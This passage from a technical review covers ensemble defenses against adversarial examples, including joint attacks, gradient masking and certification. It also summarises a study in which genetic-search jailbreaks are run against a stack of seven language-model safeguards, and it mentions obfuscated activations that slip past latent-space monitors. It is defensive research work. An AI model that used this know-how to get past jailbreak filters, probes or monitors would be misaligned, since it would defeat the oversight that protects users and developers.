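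For five networks, raising the ε used in training from 0.05 to 0.07 improved black-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 57.2% to 66.5%, but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 48.9% to 42.3%. Most pairs of networks shared fewer attacks than they did with training at 0.05. In one pair, however, 79% of attacks transferred in one direction and 48% in the other, so an average over pairs can hide a serious weakness.

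With eight networks, combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher accuracy than adversarial training alone on clean images (85.0% against 79.4%) and in the black-box test at 0.03 (76.8% against 74.9%), but lower accuracy against white-box attacks at 0.03 (40.8% against 48.9%). Yang and colleagues think that in a network of fixed size there is a trade-off between learning robust features and learning different non-robust ones.

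### Adding smoothness

The training method in *TRS* follows from its theory. For each pair of members, it adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

λₐ × |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b × max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖).

The first penalty is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. GAL's is lowest when they are opposite, but then a change that makes one network more certain of the right answer makes the other less certain, which could disrupt what the ensemble learns. The second penalty shortens the gradients at the point near each training image where they are longest, which makes the networks smoother.

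The tests in *TRS* also subject the older methods to longer attacks. These are the results for three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 steps of PGD as the white-box attack:

| Training | Clean | Black-box, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.1% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 49.8% | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 65.8% | 50.2% | 14.5% |

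DVERGE held up reasonably well, losing less than two points when the attack went from 50 to 1,000 steps, while ADP at 0.01 fell from 9.0% to 2.9%. Attacks rarely transferred between members of either the DVERGE or the TRS ensemble.

How much of TRS's robustness comes from diversity? *TRS* reports what happens when training uses only one of the two penalties. Under 50 steps of PGD, the remaining accuracy was as follows:

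| Training penalty | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Different gradients only | 0% | 0% |
| Smoothness only | 80.7% | 13.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.1% |

Smoothness alone gave over 90% of the robustness on both data sets. Making the gradients different added a few points, but only when the networks were also smooth. The CIFAR-10 ensemble trained only for different gradients fell to 0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, even at 0.01. A one-step attack left the same ensemble with 56.1% accuracy at 0.02, more than full TRS, so a developer who used only that test would have picked the wrong ensemble.

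As with ADP, diversity adds little to adversarial training. An ensemble trained only adversarially resisted PGD on 88.4% of the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly when clean at a perturbation size of 0.01, and on 76.1% at 0.02. Adding TRS raised these figures to 90.7% and 76.6%.

### When the attack follows the average

Differences between members' gradients can also make the attack used to test an ensemble less effective, as *MORA* suggested. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied ensembles that pick one member at random for each image. They proved that for linear classifiers, the usual white-box test, which runs PGD on the members' average loss, amounts to attacking a classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

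Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular gradients. Fooling either one takes a shift of 1 along its gradient, and the attacker can shift the image by up to 1.2. PGD on the average loss moves the image diagonally, which shifts it only 0.85 along each gradient and fools neither classifier. Moving directly towards one classifier's boundary would fool that classifier and make the ensemble wrong half the time.

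Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC, an attack that works on one ensemble member at a time and keeps each new change only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. They tested it on pairs of networks trained with a method that had produced ensembles about 15 points more robust under PGD than single adversarially trained networks. Under ARC, the pair was less robust than the single network for all five architectures shown. They name GAL and TRS as examples of training methods that can artificially raise measured robustness when the ensemble picks a member at random.

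This doesn't directly overturn the results above, because those ensembles average their members' outputs. But *MORA*'s attack does target averages, and it broke most of the ensembles it was tried on. The white-box figures for GAL, DVERGE and TRS are therefore best read as upper limits.

Using many more members doesn't clearly solve the problem. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built ensembles from 72 networks for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each network sees the image transformed in a different way, for example rotated or with noise removed. They report that, against static attacks on MNIST, the ensembles improved on an undefended network by 8% to 96%. Against white-box attacks on a majority vote, the error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than without a defense, and for one set of attack images it was no lower. Each attack image took about five times as long to make, a modest obstacle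 for an attacker with a fast computer.

### A transformer and a convolutional network

Besides training networks to share few attacks, defenders can combine networks with different architectures. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, combined two kinds. A *convolutional network* applies small filters across the image. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Neither kind is robust by itself, and the best white-box attacks reduced every network in the study to 0% accuracy.

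Attacks usually transferred well between classifiers of the same kind but poorly between different kinds. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, 78% of attacks on a large transformer also fooled a smaller one, but only 45% fooled a large convolutional network from the Big Transfer (BiT) family. Of the attacks on the BiT network, 14% fooled the large transformer.

Mahmood and colleagues paired a large transformer with a large BiT network and chose between them at random for each image. They explained why this can seem to improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attacks designed for the transformer always fool it but fool the BiT network only 26.3% of the time. The average success rate is therefore 63.15%, so accuracy appears to rise from 0% to 36.85%.

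The argument considers only attacks built against one of the two networks. To attack both, Mahmood and colleagues repeatedly moved the image in the direction of a weighted sum of the two gradients:

G = α₁ × (BiT gradient) + α₂ × (attention map × transformer gradient).

The attention map shows which parts of the image influence the transformer most. This attack's average success rate was 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

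They also report how often the attack fooled each network, which allows a stricter comparison. If an attack fools one network on 72.7% of images and the other on 75.3%, it must fool both on at least 48.0%. As with the 2017 detectors, an attack built against one network can fool both no more often than it transfers. The table includes a second pair, in which an older convolutional network, ResNet-164, replaces BiT:

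| | Transformer and BiT, CIFAR-10 | Transformer and BiT, CIFAR-100 | Transformer and ResNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the transformer that transfer | 44.7% | 50.0% | 14.8% |
| Attacks on the convolutional network that transfer | 13.7% | 26.3% | 5.0% |
| Joint attacks that fool the transformer | 72.7% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Joint attacks that fool the convolutional network | 75.3% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
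| Joint attacks that fool both, at least | 48.0% | 68.8% | 70.1% |

In each case, the joint attack fooled both networks more often than any of the transferred attacks could have. It fooled both the transformer and the ResNet on at least 70% of images, although they had looked like the most complementary pair, with at most 15% of attacks transferring between them. On CIFAR-10, the pair that shared fewer attacks was therefore easier to fool. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and ResNet-164 is less accurate than BiT, but the results show that transfer rates can rank combinations in the wrong order.

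The weight the attack gave each model also mattered. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the joint attack fooled BiT almost every time but the transformer on only 5% of images, so the pair's average accuracy was 47.5%. Setting the transformer's weight to 0.9998 and BiT's to 0.0002 reduced the average to 26.0%. An evaluator who tried only equal weights would have thought the pair almost twice as accurate under attack as it was.

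The pair did very well against black-box attackers. Mahmood and colleagues tried an attack that makes up to 10,000 queries per image and sees only the predicted class. Under this attack, the pair was more accurate than a single network by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Against an attacker who had all the CIFAR-10 training images and used queries to train a substitute model, the pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single network. Its accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was 98.2%.

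Low transfer is probably not the only cause of these gains. The query attack searches for the point at which the predicted class changes, and random selection can change that class even when the image stays the same. Testing a pair with a fixed rule for combining its verdicts would help separate the two effects. The other attacker used only one substitute, a transformer. An attacker who suspected a mixed pair could train a substitute of each kind and attack both together.

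### Transfer and the joint search

A pair of classifiers can share few attacks in a transfer test and still be easy to beat with a joint attack. For a given image, let A₁ be the set of allowed changes that fool Member 1 and A₂ the set that fool Member 2. A transfer test uses an optimizer to find a point in A₁, then checks whether it also lies in A₂, but the optimization does not favor points that do. A joint attack searches for a point in the overlap and needs only one to succeed.

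The two detectors with perpendicular features are an extreme case. The smallest attack that fools either one leaves the other's feature unchanged, so the transfer rate is 0% in both directions. Yet an attack that fools both only has to be 41% larger than an attack on one.

This also explains why low transfer helps more against some attackers than others. An attacker who can't compute the gradients of the target's members or query them effectively has to craft an image on a surrogate model and hope it fools the target too. Low transfer between the surrogate and the target directly lowers the chance that it will. Low transfer among the target's members helps less directly, by making it less likely that the same image fools several of them.

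### Attacks built on several surrogates

Attackers can use an ensemble too. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that attacks built on several surrogates transferred better than attacks built on one, as Liu and colleagues had reported in 2016. An image that fools five networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them, so it is more likely to fool a sixth that the attacker has never seen.

Here too, the attacker searches for changes that fool several models at once, but uses surrogates in place of the real target. Each surrogate rules out some of the changes that work on the others, and success against the target shows that some changes remain. If networks trained on the same data had entirely separate weaknesses, adding surrogates would make an attack harder to find without making it more likely to work on the target.

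The choice of surrogates matters as much as their number. In tests by Yang and colleagues, at a perturbation size of 0.03, DVERGE's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 23.8% when the attacker's surrogates came from DVERGE training instead of ordinary training, and GAL's fell from 39.8% to 13.8%. A defender who publishes the method should expect the lower figures.

### Guarantees for a combination

The accuracies above are upper limits, because a better attack may lower them. A *certificate* instead proves that no change within a stated distance, including any found by a joint attack, can alter a classifier's answer on a given image.

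Suppose a system rejects any image on which its members disagree. An attacker must then make every member give the same wrong answer. If one member classifies an image correctly and has a certificate that its answer won't change within distance r, no change within r can make the system accept a wrong answer, whatever the other members do.

Here, a test-set statistic also provides information about the worst input. A member counts as missing an image if it has no certificate for that image at distance r. If two members each miss 40% of images, and the misses are independent, the attacker could succeed on at most 16%. The earlier formula for the joint miss rate applies without any assumption about the attacker's search, because each entry in the table already accounts for every possible change within distance r. However, an attacker who can also choose the starting image will choose one of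 the 16%.

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be provably more robust than each member if their gradients differ. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by m in each of two members, and moving the image a distance d reduces either lead by at most Ld. Each member is then safe up to a distance of m/L. If the gradients of the two leads are perpendicular everywhere in the neighborhood of the image, the gradient of the average lead has length at most L/√2, so the ensemble is safe up to 1.41 × m/L. Checking the gradients only at the image itself doesn't establish that they are perpendicular throughout the neighborhood.

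The upper bound in *TRS* is a similar guarantee. Its proof never uses the fact that the attacker built the change against one particular network, so the bound also covers a joint attack that has to fool both networks. But the bound depends on the highest cosine, the longest gradient and the smoothness constant over all inputs, while TRS training controls the gradients only at and near the training images.

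*Randomized smoothing* is a more practical way to get certificates. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer. As Dbouk and Shanbhag note, this comes with a proven guarantee for the total distance (the distortion measured in the 2017 attacks). If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct answer comes up with probability at least p, the answer is safe up to

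R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

An ensemble can raise p because its members' reactions to the noise partly cancel out. Suppose that in each of five members, the correct class's lead over its only rival follows a bell curve under the noise, with the same average and spread, and that the leads of any two members have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the members reduces the variance of the lead by 40%, which raises R by about 29%, from 0.32 to 0.41. If the members reacted identically, averaging would not change R. So a correlation between members can predict a guarantee, but only if it measures how they react to this noise rather than which clean images they get wrong.

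The guarantee is still small. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.55, which is more than either certificate covers. Estimating p also takes many runs of every member, and the estimate has a small chance of being too high. Most importantly, a certificate covers only changes up to a certain size, so it does not protect against an attacker who can replace the whole input.

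## One image network with many internal votes

The ensembles so far combined separate networks. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built one from parts of a single network. An image passes through many layers before the network classifies it, and they found that an attack on the final answer leaves most of the earlier layers almost unaffected. They used this difference to build a classifier that, in their tests, matched or beat the best known defenses on two standard data sets.

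### Layers that disagree under attack

The intermediate layers of a network don't output class scores, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe for each one that computes a score for every class from the layer's activations. They left the network itself unchanged. They used a ResNet152, a much deeper relative of the ResNet-20 in the earlier tests, and took activations from 54 points in the network.

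In one experiment, they attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images to change the network's final answer to a wrong class. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The accuracy of most probes fell only slightly, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the very last layers. If the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the probes at most layers still classified it as a dog.

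They also attacked the probes one at a time and measured the accuracy of all the others. Accuracy fell to 0% at the attacked layer, but the damage was mostly limited to nearby layers. The layers formed roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and an attack on one group rarely worked on the other two. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called this *adversarial layer de-correlation*.

This is better evidence than a difference on clean images, because an optimizer made the images. But each attack targeted only one layer, so this is a transfer test. The transformer and the ResNet-164 also did well on such a test, but a joint attack fooled both on most images. Early layers are also less accurate than late ones even on clean images, so it means less when their predictions don't change under attack.

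### From one image to one answer

The defense first makes four copies of the image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then scales them all back to full size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. The network takes all four together as one input with 12 color channels instead of 3. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the small movements of the human eye, which never sees an object in just one way.

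Probes at the intermediate layers then score the classes, and a voting rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. Its favorite class now has 0 and the others are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Give each class the third highest of its scores across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

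CrossMax is meant to stop an attacker from changing the result by making one layer extremely confident. Suppose four layers score dog 3 points above cat, and an attacker makes a fifth score cat 20 points above dog. Averaging the layers puts cat ahead by 1.6 points, but CrossMax gives dog 0 and cat −3, so dog wins.

### The first results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, in the version meant for classifiers that use randomness. These are the accuracies on clean images and under attack at 8/255:

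| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions, no layer votes | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With layer votes | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three checkpoints, no layer votes | 91.1% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| Three networks with layer votes | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

The best results on the public leaderboard at the time were 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, both from networks with adversarial training. The new defense used no adversarial training. With a little added, the combination of three networks reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100.

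The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so 71.9% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list lower accuracies for the three networks after the last attack in the suite, 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The higher figures seem to come from showing the classifier the attacked images again with new random changes that undo some of the attacks. At 37.3%, the CIFAR-100 result would not have beaten the leaderboard.

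The gain in the third row should have looked suspicious, because its three members are the same network saved after each of the last three passes through the training data. They presumably share most of their weaknesses, yet combining them with CrossMax added 27 points on CIFAR-10, more than twice as much as the layer votes did. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found this somewhat surprising. If the robustness came from diversity among the members, near-copies should have added little.

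### How the vote can hide an attacker's progress

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attacked the defense again in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and concluded that much of its measured robustness was gradient masking, which they attributed to the randomness and the voting rule. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had both worked on the 2020 re-examination of thirteen defenses.

Randomness hinders the attacker because each run of the classifier applies different noise and shifts to the image, so a gradient computed on one run may point the wrong way on the next. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs, which takes more computing time but recovers a useful direction.

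The voting rule causes a different problem, which follows from its arithmetic. Suppose five layers see a dog and score cat below dog by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. An attack then raises cat's score by the same amount in every layer:

| Rise in cat's score | Final score for dog | Final score for cat | Dog's average lead over cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
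| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Over the first point of the rise, all five layers move towards the error but the final scores stay the same, so an optimizer that follows those scores gets no signal of progress. The final scores can even move in the wrong direction. If the attack raises cat by half a point only in the layer that is easiest to fool, cat's final score falls from −2 to −2.5, because step 2 subtracts that layer's score from all the others.

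The average lead, by contrast, shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the same point as the vote. An attacker can therefore optimize the average and check the resulting image against the real vote. He et al. (2017) did much the same when they left rounding out of the gradient calculation but kept it in the final check.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests fit this account. When they attacked a combination of ten separate networks at 4/255, accuracy was 4% with only the first subtraction and 22% with both. The second subtraction hides the attacker's progress in the example, but it may also make the vote harder to beat, and the two effects can't be separated from these two figures alone.

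They tested for gradient masking by replacing the whole voting rule with a plain average in a CIFAR-100 version of the network that had some adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 40.6%. They would have expected a much larger drop if the vote had been masking gradients. But the test left the randomness in place, and it measured how well the average resists attacks. It didn't check whether images built to attack the average also defeat the vote.

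*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a similar gap for another randomized ensemble, with 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Randomness alone doesn't explain such gaps, since plain PGD without averaging worked very well against randomized ensembles whose members had received only standard training. Those members shared an architecture, and the same images fooled all of them. PGD struggled when the members were more diverse, which supports the suggestion in *MORA* that differences between members can make an attack stall.

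### A mistake in the attack and a corrected result

The first version of the re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported that accuracy had fallen nearly to zero. This was wrong, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image that the previous round had produced. The code limited each round's change to 8/255, but measured it from that round's starting image instead of the original, so the changes added up. When Fort reran the code, the total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could in principle reach 160/255. Changes that large can erase the image, so the near-zero accuracy proved very little. Zhang agreed with the diagnosis, and Tramèr publicly apologized for "an unfortunate mistake".

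Zhang and colleagues published corrected results in February 2025. They strengthened the attack in steps, this time within the limit:

| Data set | AutoAttack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The defense lost 82% of its measured robustness on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. It still does better than an ordinary network, which keeps almost no accuracy under changes of this size, but far worse than the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard. The robustness still measured is only an upper limit on the defense's true robustness.

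One of Fort's two other objections was that the first attack had targeted a quick demonstration version of the defense. In a preliminary result, a stronger version that uses all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against Fort's own attack, which was limited to 8/255. This seems to be the only later variant with a published evaluation. If the exact figure is in the twenties, even Fort's attack removed about half of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured for a single network.

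The other objection was that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed an audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers as the classifier, a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of a sea. If an attack makes people see a road where there was a house, the classifier hasn't made a mistake by calling it a road. But two chosen pictures can't show how often this happens, and CIFAR images are so small that people may find some of them ambiguous even without an attack. The overall result would change only if the objection applied to a large share of the successful attacks.

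Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people, and attacks on their model often did. The corrected results also suggest that a classifier can meet this criterion and still lose most of its accuracy under attack.

### Did the layers start to fail together?

The re-evaluation shows that gradient masking had inflated the measured robustness. It doesn't directly show that the layers' differences shrank once the attack targeted all of them, because it gives no accuracy for each layer under the joint attack.

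The voting rule provides some indirect evidence. If at least three layers rank the correct class first, its final score is 0, the highest possible, and a wrong class can at best tie with it. An attacker can therefore win outright only if at most two layers still rank the correct class first, and can tie only if at least three layers rank the same wrong class first. So every successful attack involves several layers that are wrong about the same image. But some of them may have been wrong before the attack, and three neighboring layers could be enough for a tie. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already found that neighboring layers fail together.

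Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried a simple joint attack on an ordinary ResNet152, averaging the layers' scores and attacking the average. The average lost all its accuracy at a change of around 3/255, about the same size that defeated the last layer alone. The differences between layers therefore gave almost no protection when their scores were averaged, although, as with ADP, an attack can defeat an average without fooling most of the members.

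Having to fool many layers may still hinder the attacker. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) tested this on a language model that writes database queries, and found that hiding from monitors on more layers made the queries worse. For three of the four kinds of monitor, though, adding layers didn't detectably change how often the monitors caught the attack. The missing measurement for the image network would be easy to make by running each layer's probe on the images that beat the vote and comparing the results with the original layer-by-layer test.

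## Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed collected a much fuller set of measurements for language models. They attacked seven safeguards separately, gave all seven the same prompts, and then attacked the assembled stack, which let them measure all three of the quantities they distinguish.

### The stack and the attacks

The stack protects a *target model*, the chatbot that answers if no safeguard intervenes. Its members work in quite different ways:

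| Member | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks a prompt if any stretch of it looks very improbable to a language model |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks a prompt if another statistic of its surface text is unusual |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the target's activations at layer 8 |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the target's activations at layer 16 |
| Guard model | A separate language model, Llama Guard 3, that classifies both the prompt and the answer |
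| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that makes the target readier to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several randomly altered copies of the prompt, sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and returns one from the larger group |

The first five safeguards can block a prompt, and a single block stops an attack. The last two only change how the target answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each would block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

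The two target models have seven billion parameters each. Vicuna-7B rarely refuses a disguised request, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses much more readily. The attacker tried each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench three times with different random seeds, for a total of 300 attempts per member. The results below are for Vicuna unless otherwise noted.

The main attack is a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate prompts, recombines their sentences, and favors prompts that get past the defense and make the target more likely to comply. It tries a median of 720 candidates per request. The other attack tries only 24 candidates and uses a second language model to read the target's reply and rewrite the request. Against a defense, the genetic search starts from prompts already found by a search against the undefended target, so it gets more optimization than that earlier search.

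The table compares these attacks with two static ones, which use the unmodified request or add one fixed suffix to every request. An attempt succeeds only if the target gives a harmful answer:

| Defense | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model | Fixed suffix | Unmodified request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 7% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 32% | 7% |
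| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 32% | 3% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 29% | 3% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 5% | 3% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts with the fixed suffix, because the suffix is a string of improbable text, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. A developer who tested only the fixed suffix would have thought the filter was a complete defense. The genetic search was about as successful against five of the seven safeguards as it was with no defense. The aggregator reduced its success a little, and only the guard model reduced it a lot.

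The middle-layer probe also blocked most of the unmodified requests (89 of 100), but it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the search that optimized against it. The early-layer probe never worked very well. It was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it seems to detect topics more than harm.

The language model that graded the answers changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls with the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed took the majority of five verdicts. It also declined to grade 240 of the 8,003 responses. Most of these were successful attacks, since a second grader judged 167 of them harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have made each defense look 7 to 9 percentage points better than it was.

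One of the two researchers also graded 618 responses by hand without seeing the automatic graders' verdicts. The automatic graders had counted 402 of these as successful attacks, and the researcher counted 494. The sample contained mostly hard cases, so the difference would probably be smaller across all responses, but the true success rates may be a little higher than the table shows.

### The same attack run twice

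In the separate attacks, the fifteen pairs without the guard model had phis between 0.488 and 0.646, averaging 0.585. Two members that each let 74% of requests through would both fail on 55% of all requests if their failures were independent, but on 66% with a phi of 0.585.

The safeguards failed on the same requests about as consistently as the attack succeeded on the same requests with no safeguards at all, so their shared failures need not reflect a common blind spot. To measure this baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search against the undefended model three times with different seeds and compared the results. The three pairs of runs had phis of 0.564, 0.637 and 0.658, an average of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is much less than the spread of the three estimates.

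The likely reason is the one that Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs that fail together, that some inputs are harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect of difficulty in two ways:

- They held constant how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. The average phi fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of it.
- They fitted a model in which the chance of success depends only on the defense and on the difficulty of the request. In this model, difficulty alone would produce an average phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

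The fitted model is

log-odds of success = αd + ui,

where αd describes defense d, and ui describes how easy request i is to get answered. The values of ui follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.73, which is a very wide spread. If a typical request succeeds half the time, one that is a standard deviation easier succeeds 94% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation harder succeeds 6% of the time.

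The 71% may be too low, because the first method estimates each request's difficulty from only three undefended runs. The share also depends on the target. On Llama-2, where the undefended attack succeeds on only about 15% of requests, difficulty accounts for 34% of the association by the first method.

The safeguards still aren't independent, because their failures overlap heavily. The baseline shows only that the overlap needn't come from similarity between the safeguards. It's also a fairly weak test of whether their mechanisms differ, because five of the six members in these pairs barely affected the attack. Attacking two members that do nothing is much the same as attacking the undefended model twice, so we should expect a phi near 0.62.

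Pairs that included the guard model had phis between 0.014 and 0.110. The highest was with the likelihood filter, and it is roughly the maximum possible for that pair, because attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model and 72% of the time against the filter. Nearly every request that got past the guard model must therefore also have got past the likelihood filter, even though a phi of 0.110 looks close to independence.

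### How many runs a baseline needs

The baseline needs several runs. On Llama-2, the first two undefended runs had a phi of 0.504. No pair of safeguards exceeded that, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that. The estimates from the three pairs of runs (0.171, 0.237 and 0.504) were so far apart that Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that this comparison can't distinguish the safeguard pairs from the baseline on Llama-2.

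The result did hold on Vicuna under the other attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. The average phi between two undefended runs was 0.296, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.030. The result also held when human grades replaced the automatic ones where available. The baseline for the genetic search fell to 0.594, and every pair without the guard model was below it.

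Sharing a random seed can also create a false correlation. If two searches use the same seed and neither defense blocks a candidate or changes what the search optimizes, both follow the same path to the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their work had this defect, and they now give every search its own seed.

It is hard to tell how much the shared seed inflated the earlier correlations. The phi for the two probes fell from 0.75 in the single-seed results to 0.646 in the current ones, which is consistent with inflation from the shared seed. But the average phi over the fifteen pairs rose from 0.48 to 0.585. The thresholds and the grading also changed, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

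In the earlier version, Alotaibi and Ahmed also made a stronger case for measuring diversity. They argued that phi can't predict how well a stack will do but can help a designer avoid members that duplicate each other. They have since largely withdrawn this advice and now say that, at this sample size and against this attacker, phi doesn't show which members are near-substitutes.

### The same prompts for every member

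For the prompt-level comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from all eight searches (one against each member and one against the undefended model) and gave all 800 to every member. They also gave them to the undefended model, which turned out to be the most useful comparison:

| Member | Prompts blocked | Phi with the undefended model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
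| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a phi of 1.000 with each other because neither blocked any prompts, and the target gave the same answers as it would have without them. One examines the surface of the text and the other examines activations inside the model, but their correlation isn't strong evidence that these different mechanisms have exactly the same weakness. The first four members in the table hardly changed the outcome of any attack, so their high correlations with one another reflect inactivity.

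Adding each pair's own phi to the table would add little information, because it is close to the lower of its two members' phis with the undefended model. The difference is at most 0.040 for the eighteen pairs in which at most one member changes how the target answers. The other three pairs, formed from the priming prompt, the aggregator and the guard model, are only 0.015 to 0.055 below the lower phi.

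This also affects how to read a transfer test. When an attack works on several image classifiers, they usually share a weakness. Here, leaving out the guard model, prompts optimized against one member worked on that member 71.7% of the time and on another member 69.5% of the time. Most of the prompts transferred because most of the members gave the search nothing to adapt to.

A high block rate can also be misleading, as in the Llama-2 results. The model's middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its phi with the undefended model was still 0.965. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded, and its phi was 0.520. A deployer comparing block rates would have preferred the probe, although the filter stopped more attacks that would have succeeded.

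These prompt-level results come from a single round of searches, without repeated runs as a baseline. That hardly matters for the members that blocked nothing, but the small differences between the more active pairs could be due to chance.

### Attacking the assembled stack

An evaluator who has attacked each member separately can predict how the stack will do by counting the requests that got past every member. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with a genetic search against the assembled stack:

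| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone | Attack on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven members | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six members, without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Both probes | 67% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

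The guard model provides nearly all the protection in the full stack, and the success rates there are too low for a useful comparison. In the other five stacks, the attack succeeded more often than predicted, by 10 percentage points for the stack of six and by 6.7 to 8.7 points for the pairs. All five differences are statistically significant. No pair did better than its stronger member alone, so the second member added overhead without measurably reducing the attacker's success.

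The six-member stack did let fewer attacks through than its best member (57.3% compared with 64.7%), though the margins of error overlap slightly. Even this improvement was less than half of what would be expected from the separate tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interaction between members, which testing each one separately can't detect. This is plausible for members that rewrite the prompt or change the target's context, but much less plausible for the two filters. On the 800 shared prompts, one filter blocked nothing and the other blocked seven, and neither changes the target's answers. Yet the attack on this pair also succeeded about 7 points more often than predicted.

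### How much of the gap is search noise?

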